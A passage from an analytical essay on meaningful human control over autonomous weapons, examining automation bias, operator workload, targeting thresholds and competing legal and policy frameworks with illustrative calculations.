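Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as a sign of aversion to algorithms. The figure probably overstates distrust, because the study counts advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. If 236 cadets each complete five easier rounds and receive AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start would then count as having rejected correct advice.

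Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were students who took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. The survey could not reproduce a night shift or years of skill decay, and it could not measure errors of omission. Most experiments on automation bias use simulated tasks, and many use civilians. The evidence on lost vigilance in air defence comes mainly from accidents and exercises, where the effects of lost vigilance are hard to separate from those of poor training and faulty equipment.

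### What a display must show

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for automation contains several rules that would help weapon operators. Under the standard, an automated system must report its own failures, warn users if they have selected a potentially unsafe mode, let users override it, and never remove them from command. The rule on unsafe modes addresses the mistake in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. A warning that switching the launcher to ready would fire a missile immediately might have prevented the launch.

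For a supervisor who has to decide whether to stop a strike, a display should show at least:

- the weapon's current mode, and what the next command will do in that mode;
- the time left, and whether the weapon will fire or hold if the operator does nothing;
- the evidence for the classification, its age, and any checks that failed or never took place;
- the most plausible innocent explanation, with the evidence for it.

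The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their radar display. A better display might have shown that the track matched a broad missile profile, that it had not answered one of two identification challenges, and that the battery lacked the codes to send the other. This would have taken longer to read than a symbol, but the crew had a minute in which to read it.

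Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust in advice, so more information does not always help. The most effective designs made people verify the advice independently. In Cummings's Tomahawk experiment, people who only approved a recommendation did worse when it was wrong. One remedy is to ask operators for their own classification before showing them the machine's. That takes time, so it suits attacks planned over minutes or hours better than missile defence.

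### One operator and many weapons

Several weapons can need the same operator at once. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, regard dividing attention efficiently among changing tasks as crucial to success under time pressure. While an operator deals with one weapon, the others have to wait, and an alert may expire before anyone looks at it.

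Suppose each weapon raises an alert every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs 20 seconds on average to deal with one. With *n* weapons, the operator is busy for a share ρ = *n*/30 of the time. If alerts arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, an alert waits an average of 20ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds before the operator starts to deal with it.

| Weapons per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait before the operator looks | Alerts that wait more than 15 seconds |
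|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 4 seconds | 9% |
| 10 | 33% | 10 seconds | 20% |
| 20 | 67% | 40 seconds | 52% |
| 25 | 83% | 100 seconds | 74% |

Doubling the weapons from 10 to 20 quadruples the average wait. An operator with 20 weapons is still idle a third of the time, so a staffing plan based only on average workload would miss the longer wait. With 30 weapons, the queue keeps growing.

Real alerts are also likely to come in clusters. If ten drones detect the same column of vehicles, ten alerts arrive together and the last one waits about three minutes. The software could combine them into a single alert, but the operator would then approve or veto ten engagements with one decision. That may be reasonable if all ten targets are tanks in the same field, but it is dangerous if one of them is a bus, because the operator may judge the group by its most obvious members. The model also leaves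 out the time operators need to recall what each weapon is doing when they switch between them.

A force can limit the number of weapons per operator, stagger their attacks, or make each weapon hold fire until the operator has responded to its alert. Holding fire protects civilians best, but an enemy could exploit it by flooding the operator with false alarms.

### Whether training can rescue a badly designed role

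The cadet results give some support for prescribing more training after an accident, since they suggest that people with military training can be less prone to follow bad advice. Hawley also points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where organisations keep errors rare in complex conditions by staying alert to small signs of trouble. He doesn't think Patriot units reached that standard.

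Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend building routine skills first and then teaching crews to adapt to situations the drills do not cover. They quote the Defense Science Board's call for scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such training would address crews' lack of practice with rare failures, provided they stay in their posts long enough to benefit.

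But Hawley became more pessimistic with experience. He writes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training for supervising such a system would involve. US rules required "positive human control" over these systems without clearly defining it, and he saw officials treat the requirement as met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

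*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents that officials often blame on crews. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Training can teach operators to recognise a warning and act on it, but not to see a warning that the display doesn't show or to give 25 weapons enough attention. A better-trained tactical director might have remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, but a clear display would have made remembering unnecessary for that director and every later one. Designers should therefore first give operators a job that people can do, and armed forces should then train operators for the failures that remain. Researchers have been slow to help with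 that training. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues write that work on supervisory control in air and missile defence has mostly concerned design, leaving the skills that supervisors need poorly defined.

Closer supervision can make a defence less effective. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to judge every track in a few seconds would fall behind and let missiles through. In that situation, the crew's most useful decision is when to switch the automatic mode on and off. To decide well, they need to know which friendly aircraft are nearby and whether a salvo is really coming.

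## The skill and choices of designers, testers and commanders

By the time an operator sees an alert, other people have decided most of what the weapon will do. Designers choose the software's training data, the target profile, the confidence level required before the weapon attacks, and what the weapon does below that level. Testers choose the trial conditions, and in practice nobody knows how the weapon behaves in the conditions they leave out. Commanders choose the area, the running time and the permitted targets. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of all these people.

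The pilot of a crewed aircraft can be in a similar position. In *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post, the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch at the computer's prompt, typically without seeing the compound. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control, so it is a mistake to look for it only in the operator. That is convincing for this mission, where the people who approved the strike had studied one particular compound. But when a weapon finds its own targets, the people who act before launch have judged only a type of target and an area.

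### One threshold from designer to civilian

Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores of civilian objects are normally distributed with a mean of 30, and those of military objects with a mean of 67, both with a standard deviation of 10. The weapon scans 20,000 objects in a city, of which 100 are military.

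| Threshold | Civilian objects attacked | Military objects missed | Attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 453 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 55 | 124 | 11.5 | 58% |
| 60 | 27 | 24.2 | 26% |
| 65 | 4.6 | 42.1 | 7% |
| 70 | 0.6 | 61.8 | 2% |

Raising the threshold always means fewer wrongful attacks and more missed targets, but the ratio between the two changes. Raising it from 50 to 55 spares 47 civilian objects for each extra target missed, whereas raising it from 65 to 70 spares only four civilian objects in total and lets about 20 more targets escape.

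An engineer can't tell from these figures alone which threshold is right. Engineers set the threshold, but its errors harm other people. Wrongful attacks harm civilians, while missed targets mostly endanger the attacker's own soldiers, since a tank that escapes can fire on them the next day.

The right threshold also depends on where the weapon is used, so one fixed at the factory will be wrong in some places. If the weapon scans 100 military and 100 civilian objects on a road near the front, a threshold of 50 leads to about two wrongful attacks. Raising it to 65 prevents nearly all of these, but 38 more targets escape.

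Nobody in the chain automatically has all the information needed to choose the threshold. The engineers know the trade-off but not the area where the weapon will be used. The commander knows roughly how many civilians are there but may have seen only a single accuracy figure. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, want developers to explain what a 96% recognition rate "means exactly". The testers may know whether the figures still hold in bad weather. If fog raises the average score of civilian objects from 30 to 35, the same threshold of 60 leads to 124 wrongful attacks instead of 27.

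Confidence figures can also mislead, as the Air Force's missile-finding program showed. Devitt adds that a sensor may report 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it has found only cardboard cut-outs of wheels made to fool it.

Trials may also push designers towards a low threshold. Observers notice when a weapon flies past a tank without attacking, but a test range probably has few buses and tractors for it to attack by mistake. Designers can correct for this by giving commanders the whole table for each tested condition, and by preventing them from lowering the threshold below a set minimum.

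The weapon's response to an uncertain identification matters as much as the threshold. It can fly on, return, or circle and look again. Suppose it attacks only if an object scores above 50 on two looks from different angles. If the errors are independent, it attacks about 10 civilian objects and misses about 9 military ones, fewer of each than with a single look and a threshold of 60. But a second look does not help if a tractor resembles a tank from every angle.

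### McFarland's argument that software is human control

The lawyer Tim McFarland argues that such choices amount to human control even if nobody can intervene after launch. The argument, in *Autonomous control is human control*, on the ICRC's blog, has four premises:

1. A weapon's autonomy comes from a computer that receives information, processes it and sends instructions to the weapon.
2. People write the software, so it contains decision processes that people have defined, even if a person on the spot would decide differently.
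3. Apart from malfunctions, this software determines everything the weapon does. That includes software that learns, because people define how it learns.
4. A machine cannot make decisions in the way a person can, so it does not take over the decision to attack.

McFarland concludes that using an autonomous weapon replaces a human decision during the attack with a decision process that people defined earlier. Armed forces should still use autonomy only as far as they can show that the weapon will follow the commander's intent and the law. For some operations, that may require a person to approve each attack, or to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene.

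People write the software, but determining a weapon's behaviour does not necessarily mean controlling it. By choosing the training data and the learning method, engineers may determine that the software will mistake a tractor for a tank, without knowing or wanting this. Leaving out malfunctions also excludes many of the cases in which control matters most.

A reader of the post raised the problem of weapons that learn. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what a weapon can learn and to verify the result, but left open whether they must anticipate every change or only keep the weapon's behaviour within acceptable limits. The ICRC (2026) is stricter and considers that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation in ways the user cannot understand or predict.

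McFarland's argument also doesn't establish which people are in control. An earlier article, *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), says that programming a machine to make legally regulated decisions transfers control and responsibility to the people who develop and deploy it. Humans may then still have control, but part of it would belong to people who have never seen the place under attack.

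Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends control before launch with the example of an office thermostat. Its owner sets it in the morning and forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming, so the room is too cold. Wood argues that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and is at fault. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. It is less reassuring about harm, because the colleague still falls ill, which someone in the room could have prevented by turning up the heating.

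### The ICRC's reply

The ICRC also wants people to complete their legal checks before activation, but it requires the user to make them for the particular place and period in which the weapon will be used. A programmer who finished work two years earlier cannot do that, because the programmer may know that trucks and tanks look different but not that refugees will use a certain road on Tuesday.

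The ICRC also holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A technical safeguard such as self-deactivation does not fulfil the duty of precaution by itself either. A force also cannot use its weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to take a precaution. The law may require it to use a different weapon if that is feasible and would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm.

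This comparison with other weapons is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on earlier choices, but it can also support autonomy. If well-tested software made fewer wrongful attacks than tired operators with four seconds to decide, the duty to minimise harm would count in favour of the software. That would not end the dispute, because the ICRC would still insist that people determine whether an attack is lawful.

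In later work on minimum levels of human intervention, McFarland comes closer to the ICRC's position and also warns that automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not plan for. Both sides can therefore accept that good design is necessary, but they disagree about whether it can ever replace a fresh judgement about a particular place, which matters most when conditions there change quickly.

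### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive is meant to make earlier judgements specific enough to rely on. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the authorised missions, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would also state which functions the manufacturer and the commander each answer for, and what records the machine must keep for later review.

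Under the directive, commanders would have to work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, understand probabilities, and know the conditions in which the machine halts. Designers would have to develop the interface with commanders and give them all the relevant facts. Devitt takes this requirement from medicine, where misleading information can undermine a patient's directive. By the same reasoning, a commander who has seen only the low number of missed targets at a threshold of 50 has not properly authorised the 453 wrongful attacks.

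The medical comparison also gives reason for doubt. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in enough depth. But Devitt argues that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised.

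That reply addresses disobedience, but a machine can also cause harm by obeying. Suppose a directive authorises attacks on armoured vehicles along a road closed to civilians, and the army then reopens the road for an evacuation. A weapon that follows the directive may now attack a bus that its software takes for an armoured vehicle. Under Devitt's proposal, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. It could hold fire when nothing matches, but cardboard wheels mistaken for a truck would still produce a match. Devitt acknowledges that making a system detect when its own readings are untrustworthy may be an intractable problem.

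### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" altogether. Its model builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The commander would give a machine an aim, limits and a level of acceptable risk. The machine would choose its own actions within those limits, and could divide the task among other machines.

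Critics of constant supervision argue that it requires a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, so the commander who delegates a task to a machine would remain accountable for it.

Designers would have to translate a commander's aims into a form the machine can process, build in legal and ethical limits, and certify the machine for that kind of mission. Commanders would need realistic training with it to learn where it fails. The proposal is an argument illustrated by a fictional mission, and it includes no trials.

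In that mission, an unarmed ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the shortest suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, so it takes the detour. The commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the machine using initiative well.

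Giving an ambulance more freedom when it loses contact seems right, because waiting could kill the patient. Applying the same rule to a weapon would come close to the "fail-deadly" setting described earlier, because jamming would give the weapon more freedom to attack. A weapon should become more restricted when it loses contact, even if that means failing its mission. The proposal could allow for such a rule, but its main example follows the opposite one.

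The larger difficulty is predictability. Hepworth and colleagues write that their approach tries to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict everything it will do, which may be impossible. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict with reasonable certainty. Constraints could partly meet that standard if designers can show that no permitted choice leads to an unlawful attack. But the proposal also depends on the machine "understanding" the commander's aims, and its proponents concede that researchers have not yet defined or measured such understanding. Nobody yet knows how to test whether a machine can notice, as an officer can, that an order no longer makes sense when the situation changes.

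### Failures that no single engineer foresees

Even a careful designer usually knows only part of a weapon. Conn and colleagues distinguish internal components, such as code and sensors, from external ones, such as networks and the user's inputs. The components depend on each other, so an error or unexpected output in one can set off a chain of others, and investigators may struggle to trace the cause afterwards.

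This can happen even when no component breaks and each team can show that its part met its specification. Suppose one team programs a drone to fly lower when it loses satellite navigation, so that its camera can recognise landmarks. Another team trains the recognition software on images taken from 1,000 metres, and a third uses scores from those images to set the threshold for attacking. When the enemy jams the satellite signal, the drone descends, the unfamiliar angle gives civilian vehicles higher scores, and the drone attacks one.

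Testing each component separately would not reveal this failure, and testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting variations in the weather or the target.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how failures in design and testing can leave operators unable to prevent an accident. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor, and the crews, facing several alarms at once, could not regain control. An investigation by the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

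Conn and colleagues propose two databases to make such connections visible. A public one would list autonomous functions, their uses and their known risks. The developers of each weapon would keep a more detailed and probably secret one, recording how the functions should interact, what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment, and who is responsible. In the drone example, the navigation team could have learned from the database that the recognition software needs images from 1,000 metres. The database would help less with interactions nobody has thought of, and Conn and colleagues give no data on whether it would reduce failures.

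### What makes a good designer

No published study seems to link the quality of a weapon's designers to how often it fails. Armed forces keep most of the relevant data secret, so the best available evidence comes from other fields where errors can kill. The ICRC (2019) notes that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, reliability and limits on use. These standards show what engineers in those fields consider necessary, but not how many accidents the requirements prevent.

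Qualifications are easy to check but are weak evidence of whether a team will find its own mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Competent people working separately can apparently make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, so adding a second qualified team protects less than it seems to.

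Testers are **independent** when they do not depend on the weapon's success and can delay its introduction. The 737 MAX supports requiring this independence, because Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. This is only one case, and independent testers may know less about the system than its developers.

Two separate test teams can help estimate how many faults both have missed. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this estimate will often be too low, because both teams tend to overlook the same faults.

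Recorded assumptions help only if they reach the people who need them. Boeing had a record of the slow response in the simulator but kept the four-second assumption. A useful measure would be the share of later failures whose cause was already in the record. A high share would suggest that the designers foresaw the problems but nobody acted on them, and a low share would suggest that the designers did not understand the weapon well enough.

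Incident feedback probably has the best evidence behind it. Airlines and regulators have investigated accidents and shared the lessons for decades, and flying has become much safer over that time. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved, so feedback may account for only part of the gain. Armed forces will find it harder to learn this way because they often cannot inspect what they hit, and a unit may record a burnt-out civilian truck as a military one.

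But even a modest sample of strikes could reveal a serious problem. In the city example, about 13 of every 50 attacks at a threshold of 60 would hit civilian objects, compared with about 31 in the fog. Analysts who checked 50 strikes would very likely notice the difference, and the commander could then stop using the weapon there until the designers found the cause.

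## How the three criteria combine

Few weapons do well on time, environment and skill together. The crew of a missile interceptor may have only seconds to intervene, but know the weapon thoroughly and use it over open sea. An excellent team may design a loitering munition that then spends two hours over a town without a radio link. Reviewers who approve or reject such weapons must decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. If it can, they may weigh the good points against the bad; otherwise, one serious weakness is enough to rule out that use of the weapon.

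### Cook's test of time, geography and discernment

Cook wants the lawyers who review a weapon to assess it on three factors. Time is how long the weapon operates unsupervised. Geography covers the size of the area where the weapon may strike and the kind of territory, so a large stretch of open sea can score better than a few city blocks. Discernment is how finely the weapon can distinguish between targets and circumstances, and how strictly it must do so before attacking. A mine that explodes under anything has almost no discernment, while a drone has a great deal if it looks for one particular target and strikes only after identifying it and calculating that the harm to bystanders is within a limit set by a commander. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do very well on the rest.

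| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine where civilians walk | No limit | Poor | Almost none | Fails |
| Anti-personnel mine in a zone closed to civilians | No limit | Good | Almost none | Can pass, if the army removes it in time |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | A few minutes | Good: roughly 100 km, high in the air | Good: follows the aircraft the crew chose | Does well |

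The AMRAAM, an American missile that the crew can't control after launch, is a poor test of whether strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another, because it does fairly well on all three. Mines are a better test. Cook's example of a suitable place for them is the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, but even there the army would have to remove them once the conflict ended or civilians began to enter, which shortens the time they stay active. So the good location doesn't make up for the unlimited duration by itself, and the case supports offsetting less than Cook's rule suggests.

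Cook gives no scale for rating the factors and no threshold for passing, and concedes that weighing them could lead to "endless debate" and leave a grey area for states to exploit. Cook replies that lawyers already make such judgements when they weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

A more serious problem is that a weapon's discernment depends on where it is used. In the earlier worked example, 98% of the software's alarms were correct where half the objects were military, but only 19% were correct where one in 200 was. A weapon that earned a high discernment score on a test range could lose that score in a city, where it would need it to compensate for the location.

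The test also has no factor for operators, so a Patriot battery would get the same result with a trained crew as with an untrained one. And because Cook counts a weapon as under direct control as long as someone can still abort it, a weapon whose crew had only two seconds to press a stop button would get the best possible result on the time factor. Cook says elsewhere that weapons too fast for practical intervention are in effect fully autonomous, but the time factor doesn't reflect this.

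### ICRAC's conditions and the catapult

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) allows no offsetting. Sharkey restates the committee's 2014 position as five necessary conditions. A commander or operator must:

1. be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target's legal status;
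3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may cause;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Under these conditions, an hour of deliberation doesn't help if the operator can't abort. The AMRAAM does well on Cook's test but fails them because its crew can't call it back.

Cook's objection about the sling comes from Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They add that commanders have attacked without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. They argue that a standard that armies have rarely or never met can't show what is new about autonomy. They also doubt that states would adopt a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons, some of which reduce civilian casualties.

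The objection succeeds against the demand for full awareness and against requiring a way to abort every weapon. But it doesn't show that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another, and Horowitz and Scharre have their own list of essential components. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also require designers, testers and trainers to have done the work that makes effective control possible. Horowitz and Scharre therefore disagree with ICRAC mainly about which components are essential and how demanding each should be.

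They do accept that, in one case, skill and a familiar environment make up for having no time to intervene after launch. They argue that crews can have effective control over a fire-and-forget missile because trained operators understand its limits and how it behaves in certain environments.

This tradeoff is reasonable when the crew chooses the target and the weapon lands quickly, but much less so for a munition that searches for hours. ICRAC could answer most of the objection by requiring the ability to abort only for weapons that choose their targets after launch or stay in the air for more than a few minutes.

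An article on the ICRC's blog (2018) raises the opposite worry, that people may be unable to meet such conditions. It cites the limits of human thinking when people work with computers, the way algorithms reach decisions, and the speed at which autonomous systems act. If that is right, better displays and training won't be enough for the fastest weapons. If nobody can meet a condition for a certain weapon, that may be a reason not to use the weapon, or to use it only where control doesn't depend on a person stopping it, but it isn't in itself a reason to drop the condition.

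### Rules that vary with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject any single formula for all weapons. They criticise the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough, because such control places no restraint on the weapon after launch. But they think a ban on all autonomy would needlessly prohibit accepted defences against shells and missiles.

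Their solution starts from a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. By default, a person must choose the target, either alone or from a list that a program suggests. States could then agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that depend on the mission and type of target, the place, and how the weapon works.

| Use of the weapon | Least human involvement |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception | A person chooses the target |
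| Targets that people chose during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
| People or crewed vehicles, in places without civilians such as parts of the high seas or deserts | A person approves each target |
| Purely defensive fire at objects such as incoming missiles | A person supervises and can veto |

A weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm is harder to predict, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would generally move it back towards the default.

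A good environment therefore reduces the human involvement required, but only up to a point. Even in a desert with no civilians, a person must approve an attack on soldiers, because someone still has to check whether they are wounded or surrendering. This suggests that, in general, a strength in one criterion can make up for a weakness in another only if it protects against the danger the weakness creates.

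Amoroso and Tamburrini would also not normally accept a fully autonomous weapon just because its user has confined it to a box on the map. The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator marks. It can't loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that the box contains targets, or the missile would be wasted. Still, the missile selects which objects to hit, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it. The Royal Air Force had an earlier version modified for Afghanistan to let people select targets with a laser, because the purely autonomous version didn't fit the campaign's rules of engagement. By contrast, if a crew fires several missiles at a specific line of tanks, Amoroso and Tamburrini count the targets as the crew's choice, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank.

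The missile-defence exception does not seem to cover the Patriot crews' operations in 2003, even though the crews could veto shots from a defensive weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of such a rule requires a "sufficiently structured" setting, and airspace with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile hardly qualifies. They also require understandable displays and training in the weapon's limits at every level, so a better environment does not make up for less skill.

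The levels specify what a person does but not how long they have to do it. An operator who approves a target in five seconds is at a higher level than one who has two minutes to veto it, but may well exercise less control. The rules would work better with a minimum time for each level. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) likewise treats control as a matter of degree, which varies with the context and the competence of the people and machines available.

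### Kwik's sequence

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022, *Laws*) combines proposals from 2013 to 2021 into one framework. It follows the decisions of the "deployer", the officer who decides whether to use the weapon. The deployer first learns how the weapon works, what the place is like and how the two will interact, including how the enemy may interfere. The deployer then decides whether to use the weapon and, if so, limits its targets, area and running time. The knowledge and limits together make the weapon's effects predictable, and all the earlier steps make it fair to hold the deployer accountable.

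The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. An officer can't choose sensible limits without knowing what the weapon does, and a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

Kwik nevertheless accepts that officers who struggle to understand an advanced system can compensate by limiting its use much more tightly. Kwik also quotes another work's stronger claim that a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use can fully compensate for not understanding its effects. This is convincing only if officers refuse to use a weapon whose effects they don't understand, because an officer who uses it anyway has no sound basis for that decision.

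Kwik also cites earlier work with Tom van Engers, which argued that commanders can't lawfully use a weapon at all if its software is too opaque for them to understand. This seems to conflict with the idea that tighter limits can help, but the two claims may apply to different kinds of limit. A munition with ten minutes of fuel can't reach civilians if none are within its range, whatever its software does. The commander needs to know its range and endurance but little about the code. But an instruction to attack only trucks that carry guns relies on software the commander doesn't understand. Tight limits can therefore make up for poor understanding if they still hold when the software fails.

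The sources disagree most about whether someone must keep a live link to the weapon. Some regard real-time human involvement as essential, while others deny that the law requires it. Kwik includes the link in the framework but leaves open whether it is necessary. The framework can't settle the question, because Kwik compared proposals from states, organisations and scholars, not how often weapons under each kind of control have harmed civilians.

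### A weighted score that a weapon can pass with no time to stop it

Reviewers who want a definite answer might prefer a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for software that chooses its own targets and attacks computer systems. They score each weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and add up the results with these weights:

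| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| How well the state understands the weapon | 0.25 |
| How well it can predict the targets | 0.25 |
| Whether an operator can abort | 0.30 |
| Time between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible | 0.10 |
| Whether outsiders can audit its actions afterwards | 0.10 |

The pass mark depends on the environment. It is 0.7π + 0.28, where π is the probability that the most civilian-like of the possible targets is civilian. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if a target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and the other parameters as illustrative. Raising the pass mark in dangerous places seems better than treating geography as one more score, as Cook does, because it makes every other requirement stricter.

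But a weapon that gets full marks on everything else scores 0.90, above 0.875, even if nobody has any time to stop it. It would pass for any π up to about 0.89, and fail only when a target is almost certainly civilian.

The weapon can get full marks for aborting because Nayak and colleagues award them if a designated operator can abort at any moment, and they score the available time separately. It therefore gets 0.30 for a stop button that nobody can press in time. If an unusable button earned nothing, the total would be 0.60.

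Nayak and colleagues' claim that no dimension can be "traded away for a higher total" is true only when nothing else changes. A weapon that scores 0.60 on aborting and full marks on everything else has a total of 0.88. If its designers raise the abort score to 1 but leave no time to abort, the total rises to 0.90.

Nayak and colleagues rule out this result, but only in a footnote. They explain there that a passing total does not prove compliance, and that reviewers must also check each dimension against its own minimum. The minimum for time is π, or 0.85 in the example, so a weapon that scores zero on time fails. Their proposed treaty text, however, mentions only the total. Under that text, a state could avoid responsibility for harm if the weapon's total exceeded the pass mark and the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. A weapon that nobody has time to stop could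 meet the first condition. Adding the separate minimums to the treaty text would prevent this.

The gap doesn't affect the paper's findings about past operations. The eleven operations that Nayak and colleagues assessed, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, scored between 0.19 and 0.66 and fell below the minimum on every dimension. The gap would matter more once developers knew the formula and could work on whichever dimension was easiest to improve. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) avoids the problem by scoring control over military AI agents as the lowest of six measures instead of a weighted sum.

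### A combined calculation

A simple calculation shows how much each criterion can do for the others. Suppose a weapon attacks unless its operator stops it. The share of its alarms that end in a wrongful strike is then

wrongful strikes = wrong alarms × share of wrong alarms that nobody stops.

The inputs come from the earlier illustrative examples. About 2.1% of alarms are wrong at sea, where half the objects are military, and about 81% are wrong in a city, where one object in 200 is military. Operators have 15 seconds in total and finish 79% of their decisions in time.

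| | Sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alarms | 2.1% | 81% |
| Wrongful strikes if operators catch every error they have time for | 0.4% | 17% |
| Wrongful strikes if they catch 70% of those errors | 0.9% | 36% |

In the last row, operators stop about 55% (0.79 × 0.70) of the wrong alarms, and the other 45% become strikes. These figures are shares of all alarms. If operators never stop a correct attack, about two thirds of the strikes the weapon carries out in the city are wrongful.

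The environment matters most in this example. With no supervision, the weapon would strike wrongly on 2.1% of its alarms at sea. In the city, the rate would be 17% even if operators never misjudged an alarm they had time to assess. To lower the city's rate to 0.9%, operators would have to stop almost 99% of wrong alarms. Even with a 29-second window, which is long enough for 99% of decisions, they would have to catch 99.8% of the wrong alarms they had time to assess.

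Time and skill can partly replace each other. Operators who catch 94% of errors do as well with 12 seconds to intervene as operators who catch 70% with 15 seconds. But each limits how much the other can help. If operators caught only 70% of errors, 24% of alarms in the city would still end in wrongful strikes even with unlimited time.

If the weapon held fire by default, it would strike a wrongly identified target only when an operator mistakenly approved the strike in time. This would happen in 0.5% of alarms at sea and 19% in the city, but 21% of lawful targets would escape.

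### Why separate estimates understate the risk

The calculation assumes that operators perform equally well in both places, but a crowded street is harder to judge than an empty sea. Suppose the median decision in the city takes 12 seconds instead of 8, so operators finish 50% of decisions in time, and suppose they catch 60% of errors instead of 70%. Wrongful strikes then rise from 36% of alarms to 57%, although the weapon and the length of the window are the same.

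If Sharkey is right about hurried thinking, a shorter window leads to worse decisions as well as more late ones. An operator in the city also has to intervene in about four out of five alarms, compared with one in 50 at sea. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that frequent interventions tire people and make them less efficient. A tired operator needs more time for each decision.

The effects don't all go in the same direction. Operators who know that most alarms in the city are wrong may be more suspicious and catch more errors. At sea, where errors are rare, operators may stop expecting them. If they caught only 20% of the errors there, wrongful strikes would be 1.8% of alarms, barely better than with no supervision.

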